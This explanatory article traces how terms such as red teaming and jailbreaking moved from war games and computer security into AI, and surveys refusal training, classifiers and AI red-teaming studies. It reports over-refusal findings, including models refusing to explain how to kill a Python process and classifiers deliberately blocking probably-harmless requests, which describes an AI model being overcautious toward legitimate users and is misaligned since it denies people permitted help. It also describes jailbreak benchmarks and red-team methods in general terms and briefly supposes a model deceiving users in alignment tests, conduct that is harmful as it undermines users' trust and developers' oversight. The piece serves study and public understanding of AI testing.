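# How security terms such as red teaming and jailbreaking changed meaning in AI

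## How chatbots are restricted and how those limits are tested

AI developers, regulators and reporters describe the testing of AI models with terms from war games, computer security and the modification of mobile phones. Roughly, a "red team" probes a model for failures, a "jailbreak" gets a user past its restrictions, a "prompt injection" plants instructions in text that the model reads, a "vulnerability" is a weakness that someone can exploit, and a "patch" repairs it. People coined "prompt injection" for AI, but took "injection" from the name of an older attack on software. The current meanings of these terms depend on how a chatbot works and on what kind of limit its maker can place on it.

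### How a language model learns to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers train the model to do this rather than writing the rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. This produces a "base model", which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on sample exchanges and reward or penalise its outputs, often according to human ratings.

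Refusal training is part of post-training. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes it more likely to refuse such requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, did this on a small scale with several base models, using 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 safety examples. The reply in a safety example is usually a stock apology followed by an explanation. A small Llama model trained on that format complied with only about 2% of the requests in each of two harmful sets. But it also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, and it answered just 39% of one set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. When Kim and Kim removed the apology from the training examples and kept the explanation, that share rose to 71%, while compliance on one of the two harmful sets rose from 2% to 6%. They conclude that the stock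 phrase leads a model to rely on superficial cues in the request.

### A refusal that depends on wording

Programmers "kill" a process when they stop a running program, so "How can I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question. Researchers who study mistaken refusals often use it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model refused it in none of eight runs. In the same experiments, adding a short cue to the prompt induced refusals of a safe question, which suggests that models learn the language of refusal in pre-training and that later training makes it the default. After standard fine-tuning, a Llama 2 model in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) replied to the Python question that it could not assist with "illegal or harmful activities".

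In *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025), a model declined to tell a user how to kill a process. It explained how after the user wrote that they were a beginner in Python and wanted to know how to terminate a process.

The user asked for the same help both times but changed both the verb and the context, so the example cannot show which change mattered. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested single words in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless requests that models had refused, replaced one word in each with a synonym free of harmful associations, and sampled ten replies to each version. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight fairly small open models, while replacing a neutral word changed the rate by at most 2 points. The upper figure overstates the effect of wording, because some synonyms changed the request itself. When two AI judges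 that had not been involved in the rewording both agreed that the meaning was unchanged, the rate fell by 2 to 16 points.

Whether a model refuses a request can depend on chance, even when the wording stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under twenty settings each, varying the random seed (the number that starts the sampling) and the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests drew differing decisions, such as a refusal in one run and a partial or full answer in another. Larsen classed nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted text as unstable, the highest share of any category, and none of the fifteen requests about self-harm.

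Commercial models also respond inconsistently to the same request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took requests that six production models had refused, left out the plainly harmful ones, and sent each four more times in fresh conversations. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15% of these requests received at least one refusal and at least one other kind of reply. Comparing this range with Larsen's figure does not show that commercial models are more consistent, because Jordan used milder requests and a fifth as many tries.

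A model trained to refuse a request may not refuse it every time, unlike a lock, which always treats the same key the same way. If a model refuses a given request with probability *r* on each fresh try, the chance of at least one non-refusal in *n* tries is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With *r* at 0.95 and ten tries, that chance is about 40%. For many requests, *r* is so close to 1 that this makes little practical difference, and most of Larsen's requests got the same decision all twenty times. Still, "the model refuses this" describes how often the model refuses under certain conditions, and a single refusal or answer is only one sample of that behavior.

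### Classifiers around the model

Most large developers supplement refusal training with classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that sort text into categories, here "allow" and "block". *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, describes two classifiers, one that checks what the user sends and another that checks the model's reply as it appears. A reply can look harmless when read without the request, so the classifiers in the successor work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judge replies in the context of the conversation.

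A classifier lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, so a block doesn't prove that a request was dangerous. Adjusting the same classifier to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

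A classifier's block and a model's refusal may look much alike to a user, but they come from different mechanisms. Jordan logged the two separately for that reason, and treated blocks as unaffected by earlier turns in the conversation. Editing the message itself can change the result, because a classifier, like the model it guards, responds to the text it receives. Anthropic's help page on blocked requests lists editing the message and retrying on the same model among a user's options.

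"Safeguard" is the general term for any measure that keeps a model from giving restricted help, such as refusal training or a classifier. Developers use several at once because each one sometimes fails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become harder to elicit harmful outputs through attacks, but users can still sometimes do so.

### Ability, tendency and what a user can obtain

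It is easy to confuse what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards let a user obtain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Yet at launch the model's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. A user who wanted help with a laboratory result could easily have concluded that Fable 5 was poor at biology. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in the company's tests. This change to the classifier gave users access to abilities the model already had.

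A model's tendency is how it behaves when people use it in the ordinary way, without trying to get around its limits. Measures of tendency include the share of harmless questions the model declines and the share of plainly harmful requests it answers. Refusal training works by changing this tendency, so the same training also counts as a safeguard. A separate test has to measure what a determined user can obtain.

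*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often models tend to give unsafe replies and how often an attacker could get them using known jailbreak techniques. In this setting, a jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. The researchers gave eight models 264 requests, first as written and then reworked with those techniques. Unsafe replies made up 11.1% of the total for the plain requests and 18.7% for the reworked ones.

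Neither number measures ability, which matters because three of the models in the benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Their safeguards may be robust, but Maple and colleagues also list the possibility that the models failed to interpret the reworked requests, in which case a lack of ability would have looked like a strong safeguard. They recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, "because a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

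A result of this kind means little without a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what resources and access, and for what purpose. The attacker in the MLCommons benchmark controls only a single text message and has no access to the model's weights or the operator's hidden instructions. This attacker uses techniques that others have already described and wants content that violates a fixed standard in one of eleven categories of harm. The benchmark leaves out longer conversations, images and models that operate software tools, so a model could do well on it and still fail against someone who sends several messages.

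An evaluation claim is a public statement about a model's safety or ability that is based on a test. One example is "Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%", which holds for eight models whose weights anyone can download, under the threat model just described. "This model is safe against jailbreaks" is also an evaluation claim if it is based on a test, but a reader cannot tell which attacker it refers to. Even a careful claim may not hold in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in real-world use.

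### Five borrowed words

Claims about chatbot evaluations often reach the public in terms borrowed from security, and readers may assume that the terms' old implications still hold. The maker's restrictions no longer apply to a jailbroken phone, so someone who hears that a researcher has jailbroken a chatbot may infer that its restrictions no longer apply either. The researcher may have obtained only one answer, on one subject, on the fourth try.

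*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" from the US military through computer security to AI. Its meaning seems to have changed in the move to AI. After a public contest in 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that people were using the term mainly for attempts to make chatbots misbehave through prompts. In CSET's view, this usage "abandons some of its original connotations from cybersecurity", where red teams break into systems by emulating a real attack.

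Wording can have large consequences. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor.

The table gives the origin of each word and roughly when people began to apply it to AI.

| Term | Source field | Original meaning | Arrival in AI (approximate) |
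|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | War games, then computer security | A group assigned to act as its own side's adversary | About 2020; common by 2023 |
| Jailbreak | Phone modification | Removing the maker's software restrictions from a device one owns | Late 2022 |
| Prompt injection | Computer security, from "injection" attacks | Slipping commands into input that a program should treat as data | September 2022 |
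| Vulnerability | Computer security | A flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit | 2000s for machine-learned filters; about 2022 for chatbots |
| Patch | Software maintenance | A change to a program that repairs a known flaw | 2022–23 |

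## Red teams in war games and computer security

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues trace "red team" to the US military. Other histories start with a map game that Prussian officers played in the nineteenth century. By the time the phrase became common in computer security, military and intelligence staff were using it for two jobs, only one of which required an enemy.

### Kriegsspiel and the thinking opponent

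In 1811 Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian official, built a table of model terrain and used blocks to represent military units. Each player gave orders to an umpire, who moved the blocks, worked out casualties with tables and dice, and told the players only what they would have known on a real battlefield. *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) explains that this version served to educate princes. The baron's son, an army lieutenant, adapted it to ordinary topographical maps in 1824, and the chief of staff soon ordered all garrisons to play. The game became known as Kriegsspiel, German for "war game".

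Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, used wargames to test real war plans. He took the students of the War College to a likely invasion route and asked each for a plan of battle, starting with the most junior, because few would have contradicted a senior officer who had already spoken. Once they agreed on a plan, he divided them into two evenly matched teams and gave command of the invaders to the highest-ranking general other than himself. Moltke reasoned that a plan that worked against some of Prussia's best strategists would probably work against any enemy's. The exercise lost its value under Kaiser Wilhelm II because he announced the plan himself, everyone wanted to be on his team, and his side always won. Caffrey treats a thinking opponent as the usual mark of a wargame, a standard the Kaiser's games barely met.

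### The disputed colour

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, in which they say blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. A Prussian lieutenant's 1824 set did have red lead blocks for one side and blue for the other, and a Prussian general's 1876 version also set Red against Blue. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected 18 rulesets published between 1824 and 1903 and tracked their use of red, blue, white and black. But the use of red and blue in Prussian games does not show that red always meant the enemy or that the English phrase came from Kriegsspiel.

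American war games could have taken their colours from German ones, since an American officer, Major Livermore, based his own game on translated German rules in the 1880s. But American players did not reserve red for the opponent. The Japanese side was "Orange" in the naval games of the 1920s and 1930s, as Rosenberg describes in *Being "Red"*.

In the rival account, the phrase comes from the Cold War and "red" refers to the Soviet Red Army. Micah Zenko gave this account at the Council on Foreign Relations' launch event for his book *Red Team*. Majumdar and colleagues themselves report that RAND, a research organisation that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. The earliest public use of "red team" that Zenko found is in a columnist's 1963 article about a Pentagon game on the purchase of a bomber. The red team, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called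 his devil's advocates, took an outcome as given and worked backwards to how it had come about. There may be earlier uses, especially in papers that were secret at the time.

The 1963 article supports Zenko's date better than his explanation of the colour. The team was examining a purchase by its own department, and he does not describe it as commanding Soviet forces. A year later, in Sigma II-64, a classified Pentagon war game about Vietnam, the Red Team at times contained smaller teams for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union, whose team was called Green. All four were communist, so "red" could have been linked to communism, but it was not a name for Soviet forces alone. In 2017, NDU Press, the publisher at the US National Defense University, ran a review of Zenko's book that traces the term to military maps instead. These maps show one's own forces in blue and the enemy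 in red, so red teaming means turning the map around.

On this evidence, the early coloured sides came from Prussian officers, and the earliest known "red team" came from the Pentagon in the 1960s. Neither account includes a document linking the two, such as an American game designer's explanation of why the enemy was red.

### Playing a specific enemy

In the older, narrower sense, a red team plays a particular opponent as faithfully as it can. This is difficult, and the design of the game affects what the players do.

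In the mid-1950s two RAND divisions, one of mathematicians and one of social scientists, built competing versions of a "Cold War Game". According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, the mathematicians reduced economies, armies and the effects of hydrogen bombs to fixed quantities. One of them compared the human player to "an analogue computer" that receives inputs and produces decisions. In one early game the American and Soviet sides opened with hydrogen bombs. The social scientists relied on the players' judgement and knowledge of particular countries, and their game never went nuclear. The article attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which made players feel responsible for what they ordered. The games differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate one cause, but it shows that a simulated enemy's behavior may come from the game's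 rules rather than from the enemy it represents.

Students at the US Naval War College played both sides in the games against "Orange" (Japan), and everyone assumed that the Japanese would fight much as Americans did. The games prepared future admirals well for the overall strategy and supply problems of the Pacific war, but not for Japanese tactics. Rosenberg argues that this neglect contributed to a series of surprises from Pearl Harbor to Guadalcanal. In April 1976 naval intelligence sent a small detachment to the college as a permanent "Opposition Team" to play Red, the Soviet side, according to Soviet doctrine. The team replaced visiting admirals and students, who had often cared more about beating a rival officer than about playing the enemy realistically.

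In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) describes the same job from experience. He played in twelve US military wargames over five years and led Red, the enemy side, in nine of them, supported by intelligence experts. A Red commander has to fight in the adversary's style and then explain to Blue, the friendly side, why Red acted as it did. Sullivan adds that Red players fight these imaginary wars repeatedly, while many Blue players are trying out their plans for the first time. A Blue defeat therefore shows that a plan can fail against a well-practised opponent, but not how likely defeat would be in a real war.

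Blue's commanders can also refuse the result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large exercise meant to validate a new approach to joint operations, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led Red and exposed flaws in the approach. The organisers reset the game and heavily constrained his team. Sullivan uses the case as a warning, and says that Blue players still dismiss unwelcome moves as things that "would never happen" or complain that Red cheated.

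### Challenging one's own side

McNamara's devil's advocates already belonged to another tradition, in which a red team questions the assumptions and plans of the organisation it serves. Such a team does not have to imitate anyone or attack anything, and may do all its work in meetings and report in a memo.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up a unit of this kind two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the agency's director, George Tenet, wanted analysis so different from the usual product that it would anger senior officials. The Red Cell, as Tenet named it, began with six or seven people and deliberately included no experts on terrorism. Zenko thinks experts are the least likely to see another way of framing their subject. The Red Cell's papers carried a distinctive stamp so that readers would not mistake them for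 the agency's official view.

The US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth trained officers in similar methods, teaching them to question assumptions and bring contrary views into planning. Majumdar and colleagues connect the school to the failure to foresee the 2001 attacks and to later intelligence failures in Iraq.

Red teaming depends on independence. A US Joint Doctrine Note, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, advises that red teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, and that different people approve each group's conclusions even when both study the same problem. But an independent team is not necessarily neutral. In 1976, hardliners in the Ford administration disbelieved the CIA's estimate of Soviet strategic power, and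 the agency's director gave outside experts, known as Team B, access to the same intelligence. Team B reached a much more hardline conclusion, as its sponsors had hoped.

The two senses are easy to confuse because they share a name. The US Navy's Red Cell, formed in 1984, staged attacks on naval bases, ships and nuclear submarines to test their security, while the CIA's Red Cell, formed seventeen years later, wrote papers. NDU Press cautions that Zenko uses "red teaming" more broadly than usual, since his book covers simulations, break-ins and contrarian analysis. But the broad use is not new, because the earliest example Zenko found was a team of devil's advocates.

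Zenko considers self-criticism harder than imitating an enemy. A team can play a foreign enemy without embarrassing anyone in its own organization. Zenko told the audience that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had people who played the Islamic State, and that commanders did not find the results very useful.

### From tiger teams to red teams

Computer security adopted the first sense and added real break-ins. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government communications, pioneered these red teams in the 1980s. Independent evaluators imitated attackers, looked for weaknesses in classified systems and identified what needed repair. "Tiger team" was an early name for groups of hired specialists who did similar work, and Majumdar and colleagues discuss it in connection with the 1990s.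 Their history is second-hand and partly concerns secret systems, so the dates are best read as approximate.

From 9 to 13 June 1997, the US Defense Department ran Eligible Receiver 97, a well-known exercise in which the NSA acted as the red team. It was part of a programme of exercises held without advance notice. It combined mock cyberattacks with simulated hostage seizures and special operations raids, and it included other intelligence agencies as well as power and communications companies.

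After 2001, organisations increasingly asked red teams to test buildings and staff along with networks. Majumdar and colleagues quote a US government catalogue of security controls, which calls for exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems". Before the exercise, the client and the team agree on rules of engagement that specify the methods the team may use, the systems that are off limits and whom to call if something goes wrong. Testers who enter a building often carry a letter of authorisation, because the guards who stop them will not know about the test.

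### How a red-team exercise differs from other tests

Security practitioners distinguish red-team exercises from three other kinds of assessment. Actual contracts blur the lines, and some companies sell an ordinary penetration test under the more impressive name, but the typical differences are these:

| Assessment | Goal | Scope | Do the defenders know? | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
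| Audit | Check whether the organisation follows a chosen standard | The rules and controls in that standard | Yes | A list of requirements met and not met |
| Vulnerability scan | Find known weaknesses with automated tools | Machines and programs that the scanner can reach | Usually | A list of possible weaknesses, often ranked by severity |
| Penetration test | Find weaknesses and show that an attacker could exploit them | A defined computer system | Usually | The weaknesses exploited, with evidence and suggested repairs |
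| Red-team exercise | Reach an objective as a particular adversary would, and see how the defenders respond | The whole organisation, within the rules of engagement | No, apart from a few managers | The route taken, what the defenders noticed and what they did |

A red team picks something an attacker would want and looks for any way to get it, including ways that no standard mentions, whereas an auditor looks for evidence that the organisation meets each requirement on a list. An organisation can pass every item of an audit and still lose its data, and the items it fails may be ones that an attacker could not exploit.

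Suppose a manufacturer with 2,000 employees worries that criminals will steal its staff records and demand money for them. The company wants to know whether its payroll data is safe.

An auditor checks compliance with a company's rule that managers must review access to the payroll system every three months. The last four reviews are signed and on file, so the company passes. A vulnerability scan of the payroll server finds one missing software update. A penetration tester then spends two weeks on the payroll application, with the IT department's full knowledge, and discovers that a logged-in employee can open a colleague's payslip. The company fixes both problems. All three assessments are accurate and useful.

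Only the head of security, the finance director and a lawyer know about the red-team exercise that follows. The team aims to copy a dummy record that the finance director has placed in the payroll data. A team member poses as a personnel clerk and persuades the help desk to reset the clerk's password. The clerk has no access to the payroll server, but a shared folder contains a spreadsheet exported from that server months earlier for a budget meeting. The spreadsheet includes the dummy record because the finance director added it to every copy of the data he could find. On the third day, a security analyst sees an alert about the clerk's login from an unfamiliar place and dismisses it, assuming the clerk is on a business trip.

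The team never touched the payroll server, so perfect results on the scan and the penetration test would not have stopped the team. In its report, the team recommends a stricter identity check at the help desk, a rule for deleting exported files, and a phone call to the employee whenever such an alert appears. Each recommendation needs an owner and a deadline, and the team may return later to see whether the changes work.

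A red team in the second sense could have helped the same company without stealing anything. It might have asked why the budget meeting needed individual salaries, or whether the company should keep the records of people who left ten years ago.

### What the security sense implies

Security specialists who hear that someone has red-teamed a system can reasonably expect the work to have certain features. AI developers later applied the word to work that may lack some of them.

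1. The team imitates a named adversary, or at least a definite type, with certain skills, resources and aims. The manufacturer's result concerns criminals who can make a convincing phone call. It says little about a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest payroll manager.

2. The target is a whole organisation, with its staff, buildings and habits. One tester in Zenko's book walks into offices in a shirt that reads "your company's IT guy", and employees let him through. Zenko argues that a company should not dismiss them for it, because the fault lies in its security culture and not in any one person.

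3. The defenders respond, usually without knowing that the attack is a test. Zenko said that people who break in for a living never fail. If that is even roughly true, a successful break-in tells the client little by itself, and the more informative results are how long it took, whether anyone noticed and what they did next.

4. The team delivers a report to someone with the power and the duty to act on it. As CSET (2025) points out, red-teaming measures security but does not improve it, and it can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

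However skilled or successful a red team is, it does little good if the organization doesn't act on its findings. Zenko described executives who read a troubling report and did nothing, so the next team found the same weak passwords and poorly divided networks. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration formed a red team of six or seven security experts, who consistently smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team reported its findings, but the agency did little to make the airlines improve.

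## What red teaming came to mean in AI

Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018 and at first ran it much like any other security team. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, gives that year in a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, but CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives 2019. Few people did this work at the time.

### Attacking machine learning as software

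At first the team targeted classical machine-learning systems, such as programs that recognise images or detect fraudulent web pages. An attacker might try to steal the model, or alter an input so that the program misjudges it, as when researchers got an image-recognition system to mistake a panda for a gibbon. The team worried about confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as emulating hostile states and other well-resourced attackers. In 2020 the team released Counterfit, a tool that automates attacks on AI systems, and worked with the research organisation MITRE on a catalogue of such attacks for security staff.

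When the team got early access to GPT-4 in 2022, it found that its attacks, list of failure types and procedures no longer worked. It also had to reconsider who the attacker was, because people with no technical skill could now make a system misbehave by typing to it. Some of the resulting harm did not involve stolen data.

Another group at Microsoft, led by Forough Poursabzi, was already studying whether generative AI could harm people, either because someone intended it or because developers had overlooked flaws. The two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, according to *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024). In an August 2023 post for security professionals, Microsoft described AI red teaming as "an umbrella term" that covered both attacks on a system and harmful content, such as stereotypes and glorified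 violence. Dozens of Microsoft experts had spent hundreds of hours looking for both kinds of problem before the company released Bing Chat.

### Models, crowds and experts

AI developers were meanwhile applying the term "red teaming" to work that had never been part of computer security. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on people to write test prompts for language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used a second model to write them. This "red" model generates a test input *x*, the model under test produces a reply *y*, and a classifier *r*(*x*, *y*) judges whether the reply is harmful. The researchers keep the inputs that drew harmful replies. They can also steer the red model towards a chosen kind of input, which they could not do when they searched existing text for test cases.

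This procedure is easy to repeat on a large scale, but it finds only the failures that the classifier can detect. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that developers train such classifiers on existing collections of offensive dialogue, which cover only some kinds of offence. The red model is also used only to elicit bad replies. A thief who wants payroll records will try another route when one fails, whereas the red model produces more inputs.

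Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They hired several hundred crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online for pay, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers had no special training, and they both provoked the replies and judged them. The published dataset contains 38,961 attacks, a count of attempts rather than separate weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues note that some workers, short of time, repeatedly returned to a subject where harmful replies were easy to get.

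Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test the model, most of them from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the branch of online companies that deals with abuse. OpenAI first guessed which areas carried the highest risk, tested those and adjusted as it went. Gillespie and colleagues observe that outside experts in such arrangements may receive free use of the model, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. Developers sometimes give experts a version without safeguards, and the exercise then tests what the model can do.

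By the spring of 2023, a "red team" in AI could be a program, a crowd of temporary workers or a panel of specialists, and none of them had to break into anything.

### The job in 2026

Microsoft has since described its own practice in more detail than most companies have. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations. It describes each by the system tested, the person the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The testers may imitate a scammer or "a typical chatbot user" with no bad intentions.

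Their case studies show how much the term now covers. In one, testers found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach internal resources. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's sex. They generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the results by hand. In a third, they played a user in distress in long conversations with a chatbot. The NSA's testers of 1997 would have recognised the video flaw as the kind of problem they looked for, but probably not the results of the image test.

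Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude safety benchmarking from red teaming. A safety benchmark runs a fixed set of prompts through several models and compares the scores, so it can measure only harms that someone has already defined. Their team looks for harms that nobody has defined yet, or that arise only in a particular product, and leaves benchmarking to other groups at Microsoft. They consider the two complementary, since a harm that red teamers discover can be added to the next benchmark.

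The team had grown further by June 2026, when CSO Online reported that it included a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons. Its members regularly play characters, including "a teenager with a potty mouth". Microsoft still keeps a separate red team for conventional security, but the two work more closely together now that AI systems act on databases and payment systems as well as producing text. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026), Siva Kumar announced an alliance with universities and regional experts outside the company.

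Other recent uses of the term are broader in some ways. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) count a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They work for Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. Because most people who ask a model for help with computer security are defending a network, the three want a red team to test whether the model can tell defenders from attackers. They ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse through several models. The leading model with openly available weights gave a violating reply 44% of the time, every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. By Microsoft's distinction, at least that comparison looks more like a benchmark.

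*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by who took part, how many took part and what they did. Its categories range from fewer than 100 participants to at least 1,000, and include both crowdworkers and experts. In some exercises, people only judged replies and did not write prompts, which would probably be an unusual role on a security red team.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

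Feffer and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether such a loose practice could support regulation. They looked for public accounts of red-teaming exercises and found six: Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its model Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the public event at the DEF CON hacker conference.

The exercises differed widely. Some had a definite subject, such as risks to national security, but more had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behavior. Crowdworkers and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and could use only the model's ordinary interface. The short sessions may explain why they tended to report the failures that were quickest to find. Specialist teams had fewer limits, and two developers mentioned testing for six or seven months before release. Those months cover a whole programme,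 not one person's work, so they do not show how much longer each expert worked.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behavior, and none came with a complete account of its cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own team may never recommend a step as drastic as withholding a model, while outsiders who might recommend it have no power to impose it. But a search of public reports was likely to miss cases where testing did stop a release, because companies have little reason to publish tests of models they abandon.

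Even a published account of why a model was not released might not settle whether red teaming stopped it. For example, a developer might shelve a model because it deceived users in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A test that gives a model a task and observes what it does needs no adversary, so whether it counts as red teaming depends on the definition used.

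Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and sorted them by method and kind of harm. In the "brute-force" category, people write prompts and check the replies by hand, sometimes with help from an AI system. In an algorithmic search, a program starts from one prompt and keeps altering it until the model fails. A targeted attack goes after a particular part of the system, such as a stage of its training or its poor handling of a less common language.

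They call some harms, such as hate speech, "dissentive" because people disagree about what belongs in the category and how bad it is. They call others "consentive" because they think everyone agrees that a model should never produce them. Examples include leaked private data and material for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords.

| Method | Contested harm | Agreed harm | Both | Neither | Total |
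|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Brute force with AI | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Targeted attack | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with contested harms. Feffer and colleagues think this is a poor use of effort, partly because training a model against such harms can make it refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Their evidence that researchers use "red-teaming" in varied ways is weaker than the table suggests. They searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", so some of the variety comes from the search rather than from how researchers use the word.

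The distinction between contested and agreed harm may also be unreliable. Feffer and colleagues class phishing material and insecure code as agreed harms, which a model should never produce. But a company that trains its staff to spot phishing needs realistic examples, and a programming teacher may want insecure code for students to repair. Oathout and colleagues would count a refusal in such cases as the model's mistake.

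#### The question bank

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for future exercises, as a starting point and not a finished standard. Before the exercise, its organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, which safeguards are in place, what threat model they assume, and what would count as success. During it, they should record who is on the team and why, what instructions the team received, and whether its time, computing power and access resemble those of a real adversary. Afterwards, they should state what the exercise cost, who may read the findings, who is responsible for repairs, and how anyone will check that they work.

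Suppose a company announces that 50 experts red-teamed its new model for six months. The company has disclosed how many experts took part and how long they worked, but not whether they tested the version that customers now use or what result would have made it delay the release.

#### The charge of security theater

The article's subtitle asks whether red-teaming is a silver bullet or "security theater", a phrase for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming, as publicly defined, verges on theater when people offer it as the answer to every concern about a model. They worry that companies could use it as a stamp of approval, reporting that red-teaming took place without giving details of what they found or fixed.

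Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do effective red-teaming in private, and they report that in all six cases it exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence shows only that outsiders cannot judge the work from what companies publish. Some in the industry shared the complaint. When the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments, firms with red-teaming experience were among those that wanted clearer guidance.

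### What practitioners count as red teaming

Company announcements leave out much of testers' daily work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. More than half had been doing so for less than a year.

Participants' definitions of red teaming varied with their employers. Two people at firms that test other companies' systems described something close to the security sense, in which they stood in for hackers and looked for flaws in networks and software. Employees of technology companies spoke more of evaluating how systems and users respond. A risk management specialist compared the job to content moderation done in advance, and another participant thought of red teams as security guards for AI. At a large social media platform, one man's team of four checked AI-written comments against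 lists of keywords and discussed only those keywords. He called this red teaming, although many companies would call it filtering.

Ren and colleagues found little separation between the red team and the blue team, which defends the system. The same person might plan an attack, carry it out and then recommend the repair. This is efficient in a small company, but it gives testers a stake in the result. One contractor said of managers, "They want the blue team to win." The contractor's team had got a system to invent news of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the stories might work as social media promotion, but later they angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

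Testing usually took place after the product was finished, just before its release. Few participants had drawn on research about users, and when interviewers asked whom they were protecting, their answers ranged from teenagers to people who are easily misled to "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. The study covered 17 people from one country, recruited partly through one another, so it cannot show how common these practices are. Ren and colleagues also left out two people who tested AI for textile factories, because their work did not concern harm to users, so the sample leans towards people who test for harmful content.

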